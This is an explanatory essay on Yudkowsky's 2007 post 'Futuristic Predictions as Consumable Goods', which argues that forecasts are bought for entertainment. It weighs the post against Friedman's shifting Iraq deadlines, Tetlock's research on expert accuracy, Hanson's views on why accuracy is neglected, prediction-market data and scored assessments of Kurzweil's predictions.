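# "Futuristic Predictions as Consumable Goods": Yudkowsky on forecasts bought for entertainment

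## What the 2007 post argues

"Futuristic Predictions as Consumable Goods" is a short blog post about why people keep making forecasts that fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published it on 10 April 2007. He argues that people produce and enjoy predictions in the present, for the pleasure or dread they bring, so forecasters gain or lose little depending on whether they are right. The argument applies mainly to futurists, people who make public predictions about technology or society, usually years ahead, though the post opens with a newspaper columnist and the Iraq war.

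In 2007 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The post, which takes about a minute to read, appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human judgement whose other main writer was the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts moved to LessWrong, a community site that grew out of the blog, and this one is still there.

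### Six months in Iraq, three to five years in AI

Yudkowsky opens by reporting that Wikipedia's article on the Friedman Unit listed more than 30 cases between 2003 and 2007 in which someone had called the next six months the critical period in Iraq. Eight came from the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. An editor copied this opening paragraph into the LessWrong wiki's *Friedman unit* entry. Yudkowsky then writes that some of his colleagues in AI had been predicting spectacular success for their projects in "3-5 years" for as long as he had known them, since at least 2000. A three-year prediction made in 2000, and renewed each time, would have expired twice by the time he wrote.

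The Friedman Unit is a joke unit of time equal to six months. The blogger Duncan Black, who writes as Atrios, coined it on 21 May 2006, according to old Wikipedia text preserved in America's Future's *The Friedman unit* (2009). Five days earlier, the media watchdog Fairness & Accuracy in Reporting (FAIR) had published a list of Friedman's deadlines.

That list, FAIR's *Tom Friedman's Flexible Deadlines*, starts in November 2003, when Friedman wrote that the next six months in Iraq were the most important in American foreign policy "in a long, long time". In December 2005 he gave the country six months on CBS, on PBS and in his own column within four days. In May 2006 he told MSNBC that we would find out "in the next year to six months—probably sooner". Even a reader who knows nothing about Iraq can see that some of these forecasts failed, because Friedman would not have needed a new deadline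 in December 2005 if the six months after November 2003 had settled the matter.

Friedman's forecasts leave very little to score except the date, though, because he nearly always said when the outcome would become clear and hardly ever what it would be. In January 2006 he told CBS that Iraq's new government would either turn out inclusive, in which case America would stick with it, or "the bottom's going to fall out".

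Later accounts credit FAIR with at least fourteen such statements, while Yudkowsky gives eight. FAIR's page now lists thirteen. Pipes (2006), in *Thomas Friedman's Iraq Predictions*, counted fourteen, and his copy of the list includes a June 2004 radio interview that is missing from FAIR's. Only five of the fourteen give six months as the only timeframe. Three more give "six to nine months". The other six are looser, giving three to six months, "the next few months", a matter of weeks or months, or, in the radio interview, a week, a month or six months. Wikipedia's editors may have reached Yudkowsky's eight by adding the "six to nine" statements to the first five. The match could also be a coincidence, since their list continued into 2007 and FAIR's stopped in May 2006. Friedman did keep moving the deadline, but the term "Friedman Unit" makes his habit sound more regular than it was.

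### The argument in steps

Why would anyone go on doing this, and why would anyone go on listening? LessWrong's editors condensed Yudkowsky's answer into a sentence, which a reader reposted in 2011 in *[SEQ RERUN] Futuristic Predictions as Consumable Goods*, part of a community project to reread his old posts one by one. Predictions, in this summary, are "created and consumed in the now". They serve to produce "feelings of delicious goodness or delicious horror", and useful advice about the future is not the point. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

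1. People enjoy a prediction when they hear it. The thrill or the shudder comes at once, whatever happens later.
2. They forget the prediction before it falls due.
3. Buyers therefore reward the producer for appeal, with attention, sales or invitations, and the producer repeats whatever appealed.
4. The producer forgets too. Nobody has to lie for the cycle to continue, because each new forecast can be as sincere as the last.

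Yudkowsky seems to have compared forgetting a year-old forecast to forgetting what one ate for breakfast on a particular day. In the 2011 thread, one reader answers what looks like a line from the post: "Can you remember what you had for breakfast on April 9th, 2006?" The reader believes it was Cheerios.

Yudkowsky's argument combines observation with conjecture. The claim that people enjoy forecasts as they hear them is close to plain observation. Anyone can check it on themselves, and a newspaper gets its money long before the deadlines in its forecasts arrive. That both the audience and the producer forget the forecasts is conjecture. His two examples show forecasters repeating themselves, which fits his theory but also fits many others. He infers that producers repeat what appeals, which follows if people do forget or if something else stops them from punishing a wrong forecast.

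People did remember Friedman's forecasts. FAIR had put his deadlines side by side, and bloggers had named a unit after him. ThinkProgress' *Friedman Defends Repeated Prediction That 'The Next Six Months Are Crucial'* includes the transcript of his later exchange with the CNN host Howard Kurtz. Kurtz asked whether he was conscious of having shifted his position. "Not really", Friedman answered; the story was evolving, he was tracking the situation on the ground, and his critics on the left and the right all wanted "to be proven right". He conceded no mistake. Forgetting can't explain that exchange, because Kurtz had just reminded him. The forecasts were protected because Friedman could reinterpret them and because a miss had very few consequences for him beyond some mockery.

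Pipes recommended FAIR's list to his readers as "quite funny", and the Huffington Post named the Friedman Unit its best new phrase of 2006. An audience kept track of Friedman's record once somebody had made it entertaining. This is good evidence that enjoyment drives what people pass on, but rather poor evidence that they can't remember. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely a known outcome looked beforehand, might also make a failed prediction seem less bad even to people who remember it. Hanson later offered his own explanation for the lack of interest in accuracy.

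Many of the people who called the next six months critical were officials and generals. The Christian Science Monitor's *Next six months critical to US's effort in Iraq... again?* recounts that Zalmay Khalilzad said in June 2005 that the next nine months would be critical, and in June 2006, as American ambassador in Baghdad, that the next six would be. An ambassador who talks this way is most likely asking voters and allies for patience, and may not care whether they enjoy the forecast. The AI colleagues might have been keeping funders interested, or they might simply have been too hopeful about their own work. All of these people used a forecast to get something in the present, as Yudkowsky says, but his account of what they got, pleasure and horror, fits the columnist better than the ambassador.

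The essayist Gwern agrees with Yudkowsky in *Prediction market*, and adds that most people's predictions are entertaining performances that signal partisan loyalty, and that it is a mistake to judge them as right or wrong. The wiki's summary does not mention loyalty. Gwern's point about loyalty fits what Friedman told Kurtz about his critics, and it would explain why supporters forgive a failed prediction they remember well.

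### Earlier versions of the idea

Yudkowsky had been complaining about futurism for at least a year. In May 2006, a correspondent named Bob Seidensticker asked him on the mailing list SL4 what to do about irresponsible predictions, and whether somebody should sound the alarm. Seidensticker wrote that the public buys these predictions because people assume the forecaster knows more than they do. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, replied that popular futurism was in such a bad state that repairing it would take his whole life, and he had "larger fish to fry". He thought building an AI would be easier than getting people to stop predicting when AI would arrive. He also remarked that futurists who spin detailed scenarios "are not consciously lying". The 2007 post similarly treats the producer of a prediction as innocent, because the producer forgets it along with everyone else.

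Seidensticker's buyer, however, believes the forecast and is deceived, while the buyer in Yudkowsky's 2007 post wants a feeling, gets it, and moves on. Publishing track records (a forecaster's past predictions, scored against what happened) should change what people buy if Seidensticker was right, but most buyers would never look at them if Yudkowsky was.

The other early version is a blunter comment on Overcoming Bias. Late in 2006 Hanson wrote a post there complaining about amateur futurism, and someone replied: "Futurism is a branch of the entertainment industry. Deal with it." The surviving copy doesn't show commenters' names, but the response, evidently Hanson's, begins "Eliezer, yes", so Yudkowsky very probably wrote the comment. Hanson agreed that it was useful to think of futurism as show. He also asked which other serious-looking institutions were entertainment in disguise, and suggested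 newspapers, libraries, universities and think tanks.

Other readers in that discussion had different ideas about what futurists are for. One had noticed that professional futurists often speak at corporate events, where their job is partly to amuse and partly to get employees behind a direction management has already chosen. The same reader thought venture capitalists who invest their own money might be better people to ask, since they have a reason to be right, at least in what they believe "if not in what they say".

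Another reader wondered whether predicting the future was simply impossible, since accurate forecasts are strikingly rare and anyone who could make them reliably would profit greatly. This is a serious alternative to Yudkowsky's account, because it would explain the bad forecasts even if audiences cared a great deal about accuracy. Hanson disagreed, citing his experience in a group that foresaw the World Wide Web well before the general public did. Its members gained little from their foresight and on average probably lost. One group's experience can't settle the question, but if being early and right usually brings so little reward, bad forecasts would be common even where good ones are possible.

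### Bets, markets and notebooks

Readers who reread the post in 2011 mostly wanted to know what to do about it. The longest reply was about betting. Its writer had noticed that many people assume a bet always means even money, so they refuse to bet on anything they think unlikely. But a bet at odds of *k* to 1 breaks even when the chance of winning is 1/(*k* + 1). A golf commentator who "wouldn't bet" on a long putt should happily do so at 1,000 to 1, where a one in 1,001 chance of success is enough to break even. The writer would not bet at even money on superhuman intelligence arriving by the end of the year, but would certainly take the bet at 100,000 to 1.

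The same arithmetic applies to people who claim to be certain. Anyone who says they are 95% sure ought to be willing to offer 19 to 1. If they will only bet at even money, they are asking for terms on which they break even at 50%. The writer had won two bets against friends this way within six months. Another friend, who made many overconfident assertions, usually found an excuse not to bet, roughly as one would expect from somebody who makes predictions for fun.

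A second reader was surprised that nobody had mentioned prediction markets, given that Hanson had joined the original discussion. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so they can read the prices as probabilities. A third reader thought that waiting for markets was letting "the perfect be the enemy of the better", and that people should just write down their predictions and keep track.

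Bets and markets address the cause of the problem Yudkowsky describes, because they make the forecaster's reward depend on what happens. But they need a claim that somebody can settle, and it is hard to see who could have settled whether a "decent outcome" in Iraq was still possible.

A written record only keeps predictions from being forgotten, and FAIR's list of Friedman's deadlines suggests that this may achieve little by itself. Gwern describes WrongTomorrow, a website set up solely to register and judge predictions by pundits, including Friedman. Few people contributed, moderation fell badly behind, and the owner eventually shut the site down in favor of other projects. Gwern concludes that "no one cares" about public registries and that anyone who wants one will have to keep it personally. Gwern has logged well over a thousand predictions and found the habit personally useful, partly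 because it showed how few ordinary beliefs are definite enough to be proved wrong.

### What publication tells a reader

Suppose Yudkowsky is right that appeal decides which forecasts reach the public. What should a reader conclude on meeting one? It depends on how much likelier the forecast was to appear if true than if false. Take a forecast that a reader would have given a 10% chance beforehand. Suppose it would see print with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false, because editors choose mainly for excitement and truth helps only a little. The numbers are invented, but they show the size of the effect. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the forecast is true, given that it appeared, is

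(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.51 ≈ 0.12.

So the reader's estimate rises from 10% to about 12%. If the publisher had printed only one in ten false forecasts of this kind, the same calculation would give 40%.

The mistake is easier to make with a popular forecast because it is repeated so often. The repetitions aren't independent evidence. If one columnist makes the same forecast fourteen times because readers like it, the thirteen repeats add almost nothing. A reader who treated all fourteen as independent reports, each as informative as the first, would raise their probability from 10% to about 59%.

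Taking popularity as a sign that a forecast is false would be just as wrong. The reader's estimate should fall below 10% only if the forecast were more likely to appear when false than when true. Swapping the two probabilities, for example, lowers the estimate to about 8%. That might happen in a field where the truth is dull and only errors are exciting, but this further claim would need its own evidence. If buyers are merely indifferent to accuracy, the estimate should stay close to 10%.

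All of this concerns only the fact that somebody published the forecast. Readers have to weigh any reasons that come with it as separate evidence. Yudkowsky did so in the 2006 email, where he dismissed popular futurism in general but set the inventor Ray Kurzweil apart from the "random newspaper quote generators" because Kurzweil had made a detailed attempt to support his main points. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil would be "justly annoyed" by a critic who answered a whole chapter with a paragraph.

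## Political pundits and the demand for accuracy

Thomas Friedman seldom said anything about Iraq that a reader could score for accuracy. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, spent almost twenty years collecting scorable forecasts and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the book is about how accurate political experts are. A smaller part is about which experts the media want, and it mostly supports Yudkowsky's view.

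### Twenty years of scored forecasts

Tetlock's volunteers were some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) says they made about 28,000 predictions, while CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) gives 82,361 forecasts. The two counts probably agree, because the volunteers gave three probabilities for each question, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

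Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock then scored calibration, which is how closely an expert's probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated expert, events rated at 10% happen about 10% of the time. He also scored discrimination, which is higher when an expert gives high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. An expert who always hedges can be perfectly calibrated and still score badly on discrimination.

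The average expert did only slightly better than a "chimp" who gives each outcome one chance in three, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful". But specialists did only about as well as other professionals forecasting outside their own field, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*.

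The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had asked about controversial questions, and that experts might still be reliable on the core findings of their fields. The chimp also benefited from the lack of absurd options, such as GDP growth of a million percent, which an expert would have ruled out. Collins accepts this but thinks experts should have to beat simple extrapolation, which they failed to do.

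Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, so they had no audience to entertain and nothing to sell, but they still forecast badly. The wish to entertain therefore can't be the whole reason political forecasts fail, which is awkward for Yudkowsky's argument. Politics is also hard to predict, and Collins suggests that the experts may have answered off the top of their heads, since the survey was long and they had nothing at stake.

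### Hedgehogs, foxes and fame

Tetlock found that good and bad forecasters differed in their style of thinking. Their political views, qualifications and access to classified information hardly mattered. He called the two styles hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, apply it everywhere, and often call events certain or impossible. Foxes know many things, borrow from several schools of thought, and often say "maybe". The hedgehogs did worse than the chimp, while the foxes beat it and sometimes the extrapolation rule, though not by much.

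Hedgehogs were also worse at learning from their mistakes. When a forecast failed, foxes changed their views by 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If a failure should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have ended up at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%. Foxes had their own weakness. When Tetlock had experts break the question of Canada's survival into many detailed scenarios, the foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09 on average, instead of 1.

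Tetlock's finding about fame is the important one for Yudkowsky's claim. "Experts in demand", he wrote, "were more overconfident than their colleagues" who worked out of the limelight (quoted in Menand, 2005, *Everybody's an Expert*). Menand went further and wrote that an expert's accuracy is inversely related to renown, in a passage reproduced in the World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future*. The two claims differ, because an expert who says 95% and is right 75% of the time is badly overconfident but still right more often than one who says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Tetlock's own summary, in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (2005), is that good judgment is inversely related to the qualities the media prize in pundits, above all tenacity in ideological combat.

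Producers may book confident people, or fame may make people confident. Either way, the people who allocate airtime aren't selecting for calibration. Some hedgehogs told Tetlock that they were only playing to reporters who wanted glib sound bites. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock checked, this motive had no relation to accuracy or to whether someone was a hedgehog. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of the sincere forecaster, because the media can fill a studio with overconfident people without anyone having to fake confidence.

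### Remembering one's own forecasts

Yudkowsky also claims that forecasters and their audiences forget. Gardner and Tetlock similarly say that people avidly read *The Economist*'s yearly volume of predictions and then forget it. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had tested something close to this in an experiment published in a journal in 1975. The details here come from their earlier report, *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974).

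In February 1972, just before President Nixon flew to China, researchers asked students in Israel for the probability of each of fifteen possible outcomes of the trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union that May. Some time after each trip, without warning, they asked the students to fill in the questionnaire again with their original probabilities. Students who couldn't remember a number were to give the one they would have given at the time. Finally, the students marked which events they believed had happened.

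About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, a result that chance could explain. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, an event that a student had given 20%, and later believed had happened, was remembered as about 61%.

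So forecasters may remember their forecasts as better than they were, rather than forget them. This supports Yudkowsky's argument nearly as well, because a forecaster who remembers few surprises has little reason to change. Fischhoff and Beyth drew this conclusion themselves, though they called it speculation. Tetlock's experts also remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

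But the students were recalling their own numbers, and an audience may remember a pundit's forecast differently. Hindsight may work against the pundit. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no forecast, and about two-thirds of them overstated what they would have predicted for events they thought had happened. A newspaper reader who feels that the outcome was obvious all along will presumably be harder on a columnist who missed it. Tetlock's experts similarly remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. If ordinary readers are similar, a pundit's opponents will remember the misses and only the supporters will forget them.

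This would make sense if pundits were selling loyalty. Menand repeats the judge Richard Posner's observation that most pundits of this kind sell "solidarity goods", meaning analyses and predictions that make their own side feel good.

### Why firms turn down better forecasts

Gardner and Tetlock's essay appeared in *Cato Unbound*, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, with replies by three academics. Gardner and Tetlock were puzzled that governments and companies spend huge sums on forecasts and hardly anything on checking them. Their best example is the economist Kenneth Arrow, who as a young wartime statistician warned the army that its month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. Somebody told him that the commanding general knew this, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

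In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, his reply in Cato Unbound, Robin Hanson described a similar lack of interest from his own experience. He had been trying to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on sales figures and project completion dates. The companies usually believed that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but usually declined anyway. He had also heard from a well-connected reporter that a large media firm in the Washington area had abandoned a big project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. These are anecdotes, and the second is hearsay. The companies that declined may also have had doubts that they were too polite to tell Hanson.

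Hanson argues that forecasting is a minor part of what pundits, academics and managers are for. He agrees that pundits entertain, but says they also give people something clever to quote and let readers associate themselves with somebody impressive who holds a clear position. Hedgehogs are good at this because they are easy to classify. Academics earn their rewards by showing mastery of difficult tools. Managers need to keep a coalition behind a project, and a market price showing that the project will probably be late could break up that coalition. It would also take away a useful excuse. In a blog post, *Heads In The Sand*, Hanson writes that managers of failed projects like to claim that no one could have foreseen the failure. They can't say that if there is a public record of people foreseeing it.

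In Yudkowsky's account, buyers don't care whether forecasts are accurate, while in Hanson's, some buyers have a reason to avoid accuracy. Hanson's account fits companies better, because hardly anyone finds an internal sales forecast exciting. It is much harder to choose between the two accounts for newspaper columnists. Bold, simple predictions are both fun to read and easy to rally behind, so the popularity of hedgehogs and the abandoned track-record project fit either account.

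An experiment could separate these two motives by giving readers the same predictions with and without the author's name, credentials and political side. If readers mainly want the thrill, they should enjoy the anonymous version about as much, but if they want to associate themselves with an impressive ally, it should lose most of its appeal. It would also help to know whether people lose interest in forecasts they can't discuss with anyone, since they can enjoy a thrill alone but need other people to see the association.

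### Do the fans think they are buying accuracy?

In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Gardner and Tetlock answered Hanson by asking readers to imagine being a famous columnist invited by an academic to a scored forecasting contest. A bad result would damage the columnist's reputation. Even a fairly good one would disappoint, since the columnist would probably do little better than the fans and slightly worse than simple extrapolation. They thought it extremely unlikely that Friedman could perform well enough to justify his speaking fees. The sensible course is to keep sounding insightful and avoid committing to anything definite. Hanson had noticed that even Tetlock's volunteers took part only when promised anonymity.

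Like Seidensticker's complaint to Yudkowsky in 2006, this argument assumes that buyers believe they are getting a better view of the future. Gardner and Tetlock mark the assumption with the word "presumably". If it is wrong, pundits have little to fear from being scored. The Washington project is slight evidence against their argument, because a publisher can score old columns without the columnist's consent, and this publisher apparently gave up for lack of readers. But vague columns would also have made the scoring miserable work, which may have been part of the reason.

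The economist John Cochrane thought the whole discussion overrated forecasting. In his Cato Unbound essay *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, he argues that some systems are unpredictable because the people in them are paying attention. If people knew the stock market would rise tomorrow, they would buy today, pushing prices up until nobody could tell which way they would go next. If people foresaw a bank run tomorrow, it would happen at once. Cochrane would rather list what might go wrong and insure against the painful cases.

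Cochrane also thinks economists are better at conditional forecasts, such as what a tax or a minimum wage will do, and that a hedgehog's attachment to a few simple principles helps with these. He cites Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would end in stagflation. Gardner and Tetlock replied that conditional forecasts are very hard to score, because a government never adopts exactly the policy the forecaster had in mind, and the forecaster can always say so afterwards. They knew of virtually no evidence that experts do any better at conditional forecasts. Hanson thought researchers could score the cases in which the condition came true, though they would need many more forecasts, and he asked whether Cochrane would volunteer.

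Cochrane's point about unpredictability weakens the case against the buyers, because nobody can blame them for failing to demand something that doesn't exist. But somewhat better forecasts did exist. Extrapolation matched or beat the experts with very little effort, and statistical models clearly beat them, yet the media kept inviting hedgehogs.

### Legal betting, fifteen years later

Hanson doubted that better record-keeping would change much by itself. He observed that people in some cultures kept arriving late long after they had reliable clocks, because nobody thought less of them for it. He wanted governments to legalize bets on disputed questions, and he wanted it to become shameful to disagree in public and then refuse to bet.

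Prediction markets now face fewer legal barriers in the United States. Kalshi, one of the two largest, won federal approval in 2020 and overcame a restriction on political contracts in September 2024, according to the gambling-data company Blask. Its main rival, Polymarket, has returned to the United States after years of operating abroad. The two handled $0.8 billion of trades in July 2024, $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026 (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*).

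Most of the growth that summer came from sport. From January 2024 to November 2025, sport made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets’ Growth Driven by Non-Sports Engagement*. Polymarket was more mixed, with 39% sport, 34% politics and 18% cryptocurrency. Politics made up 4% of Kalshi's volume and 32% of Polymarket's, according to Pew Research Center figures that run to April 2026. On the first full weekend of the 2026 American football season, people traded nearly $5 billion on Kalshi. Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, found that 61% of this was in combination bets, which pay only if every prediction in them comes true.

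These totals exaggerate the money involved. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) points out that volume can measure potential payouts rather than what traders paid. Someone who spends $50 on 1,000 five-cent contracts, each of which pays $1 if it wins, adds $1,000 to such a total. Long-shot combinations inflate these totals the most.

Politics still attracts large sums. People traded $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms and $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections, according to Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). They had already traded $3.1 billion on the 2028 presidential race, so a distant date doesn't deter them if the contest is exciting enough. But the midterm total was only about a seventh of the $19.46 billion traded on prediction markets in a single week in September, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

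None of these figures measures accuracy. To check it, someone would have to take every contract priced at 70 cents at a fixed time before settlement, count how many paid out, and repeat this at other prices. They would also need to count sport and politics separately, because accurate prices on thousands of football games could hide a poor record on elections.

For many customers, prediction markets look like entertainment paid for with their losses. Most users in one survey said they had lost money (Scripps News, *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money*, 2026). According to a press release quoted in Gouker's *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (2026), New York City Council investigators found that individual accounts had much heavier net losses than institutional ones, as did young users compared with older ones.

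The same losses may make the prices informative. A careful forecaster can profit from being right only if someone else loses, and people who bet for fun are willing to accept losses. The prices could therefore be accurate even if Yudkowsky is entirely right about why people take part.

This kind of betting works only when enough people find a question fun to bet on and somebody can settle it. Football games and presidential elections meet those conditions much better than most of what pundits write about. Hanson wanted people to lose face for refusing a bet, but columnists today can ignore Kalshi without obvious damage to their reputations.

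## Kurzweil's predictions, science fiction and the appeal of detail

Even Tetlock's foxes overrated the detailed scenarios he gave them about Canada's future, because the details made each one seem more likely. Futurists mostly make detailed predictions, perhaps because readers find little to enjoy in a bare statement such as "computers will get smaller".

### How detail persuades

Every detail a forecaster adds to a prediction is one more thing that can turn out false. In probability theory this is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). The probability that two events both happen is never higher than the probability that one of them happens. Someone who judges the more detailed event to be more probable commits the conjunction fallacy.

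The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found professional forecasters doing this at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. They questioned 115 participants, most of them analysts for companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension, so the forecasters rated the narrower event more than three times as likely. The second group's question included a reason for the break, which the first group had to think of for themselves.

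Nobody in Istanbul saw both questions, so no single forecaster gave contradictory answers. In another experiment, which Yudkowsky described in his 2006 email on futurism, students saw the options side by side and could win $25 if the sequence they picked turned up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 125 students, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green in front, so it can't turn up unless the shorter one does too. When the researchers explained this, 76% of the students agreed and switched.

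The email also describes a study in which Johnson and colleagues asked business students bound for Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, the students offered $17.19 to cover the flight home and $7.44 to cover the entire trip, including the flight home. They offered more than twice as much for the less useful policy, presumably because it brought a clearer picture to mind. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Yudkowsky's 2007 argument because it concerns what people will buy.

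None of these experiments measured enjoyment, but it is common sense that detail makes a forecast more fun. A talking wristwatch is easier to daydream about than a price curve. If detail does make forecasts more fun, a futurist who adds it both pleases and convinces readers, and the loss of accuracy shows only years later.

Adding detail can make a forecast much less likely to come true. Suppose a picture of the future contains ten independent details, each 80% likely. The probability that all ten come true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The futurist should still expect eight of the ten to come true, and can point to them afterwards, even though the picture as a whole was probably wrong. Real details are rarely independent. If all ten depended on one invention and either all came true or all failed, the whole picture would be 80% likely. Most forecasts fall between these two cases.

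### Scoring Kurzweil's 2009

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains well over a hundred predictions for 2009. A member of the internet forum ImmInst compiled a list of them, which Yudkowsky reposted in December 2008 as *Disappointment in the Future*. He introduced it with his old thesis that visions of the future are "produced as entertainment, sold today and consumed today". He added that a television station that interviews a pundit doesn't bother to show what the same pundit predicted three years earlier.

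According to the list, people in 2009 would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies and would create most of their text by speaking. At least half of all transactions would take place online, drivers would sit back while intelligent highways guided their cars, and a neo-Luddite movement would be growing. Yudkowsky wanted his readers to ask where Kurzweil had got "all these burdensome details", not to conclude that technology is slow or to come up with an amazing vision of their own.

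Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about how accurate Kurzweil's predictions were. One counted 2 of 31 as correct on a strict reading and 9 on a generous one. Another put the share at about one in six, and a third thought most had come true. Much of the disagreement was over words such as "commonly", "routinely" and "growing". It was unclear, for example, whether a movement that went from 5,000 members to 10,000 had grown in the sense Kurzweil meant, or whether a cheap mobile phone counted as a computer, as it would have to somebody in 1999. The predictions also had a year left to come true. One reader pointed out that scoring them properly would require a probability for each one and somebody else's forecast of the same events, neither of which the readers had.

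In the most informative tally, one reader counted 6 of Kurzweil's 7 purely technical predictions as right, but only 5 of the 24 that depended on what people would do with the technology. Many of the misses relied on the same expectation about speech recognition, so they failed together. The ten-details calculation leaves out this kind of dependence. Speech recognition was also Kurzweil's own field, which reminded one reader of Tetlock's hedgehogs. Another reader thought that dictation software was already very accurate by 2008, but that most people found a keyboard more useful.

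Kurzweil rated himself far higher. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (meaning that he expected the thing within a few years), 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He reached these figures partly by reading his own words very generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as true because people carried devices in shirt pockets, hung them from belt loops and wore iPods as pins. He also counted three-dimensional chips as "commonly used" because manufacturers used them in most image sensors of one type, though he conceded that they weren't yet common in all chips.

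In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh report an outside assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. They split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers with the same instructions and in a randomized order. A statement counted as true if it was true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecidable. A second group of volunteers, recruited through a website called Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30% true and 57% false, according to *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong's first report of the results. The second group's assessment was neither blinded nor randomized, so it deserves less weight.

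Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for predictions this specific. They took it as support for Kurzweil's method, which is to extend exponential trends in computing and guess how people will use the results. The gap between 42% and the 86% he gave himself worried them, since a forecaster who can't see his misses won't learn from them. Part of the gap may come from how people split the text into predictions. One volunteer marked "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false, and the next sentence, which said that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. Counting these separately turns a failed forecast about roads into one hit and one miss.

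In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. This time about half the assessments were "false", and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The volunteers were unanimous on just five predictions, all of which they marked false. All five were about virtual presence, including lifelike three-dimensional phone calls, a fully convincing artificial sense of touch, and sex with distant or simulated partners. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. These results are only weak evidence that exciting predictions fail and dull ones come true, because they cover one forecaster and a handful of predictions, and virtual reality may simply have been hard to build. A reader of the 2008 post had suggested a similar link between excitement and error, arguing that publishers pick the most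 exciting authors and that these authors expect the fastest change.

Kurzweil is an exception to Yudkowsky's picture of a producer who forgets his predictions. He published more than a hundred pages about his and complained that critics picked out the misses. He also had a commercial reason to care. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, his businesses depend on the credibility of his vision. One of them, Singularity University, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technologies. Customers who wanted only a thrill would hardly need to hear his claim that he was right 86% of the time, so some probably wanted accuracy, or at least the impression of it. But few would have checked the figure, and because he scored himself, it put very little pressure on him to be right.

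In 2006 Yudkowsky called Kurzweil "a serious, honest, on-the-front-lines futurist". His main criticism was that Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, "includes far, far too many details to be true". The prediction that somebody will create AI, for example, is necessarily more probable than Kurzweil's prediction that somebody will create it by reverse-engineering the human brain. Yudkowsky then noticed that his criticism would apply equally to a detailed physics textbook. The number of details alone doesn't discredit a book, because each may have strong evidence behind it. A critic has to show that a particular detail is doubtful, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't done so.

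### Other futurists' records

The engineer and blogger Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and checked those whose predictions were old enough to judge. Luu scored Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score. In Luu's view, these futurists had one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, and only superficial knowledge of the subjects they applied them to. They also rarely examined their mistakes. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can advertise the 20, and Luu considers this a good way to become famous.

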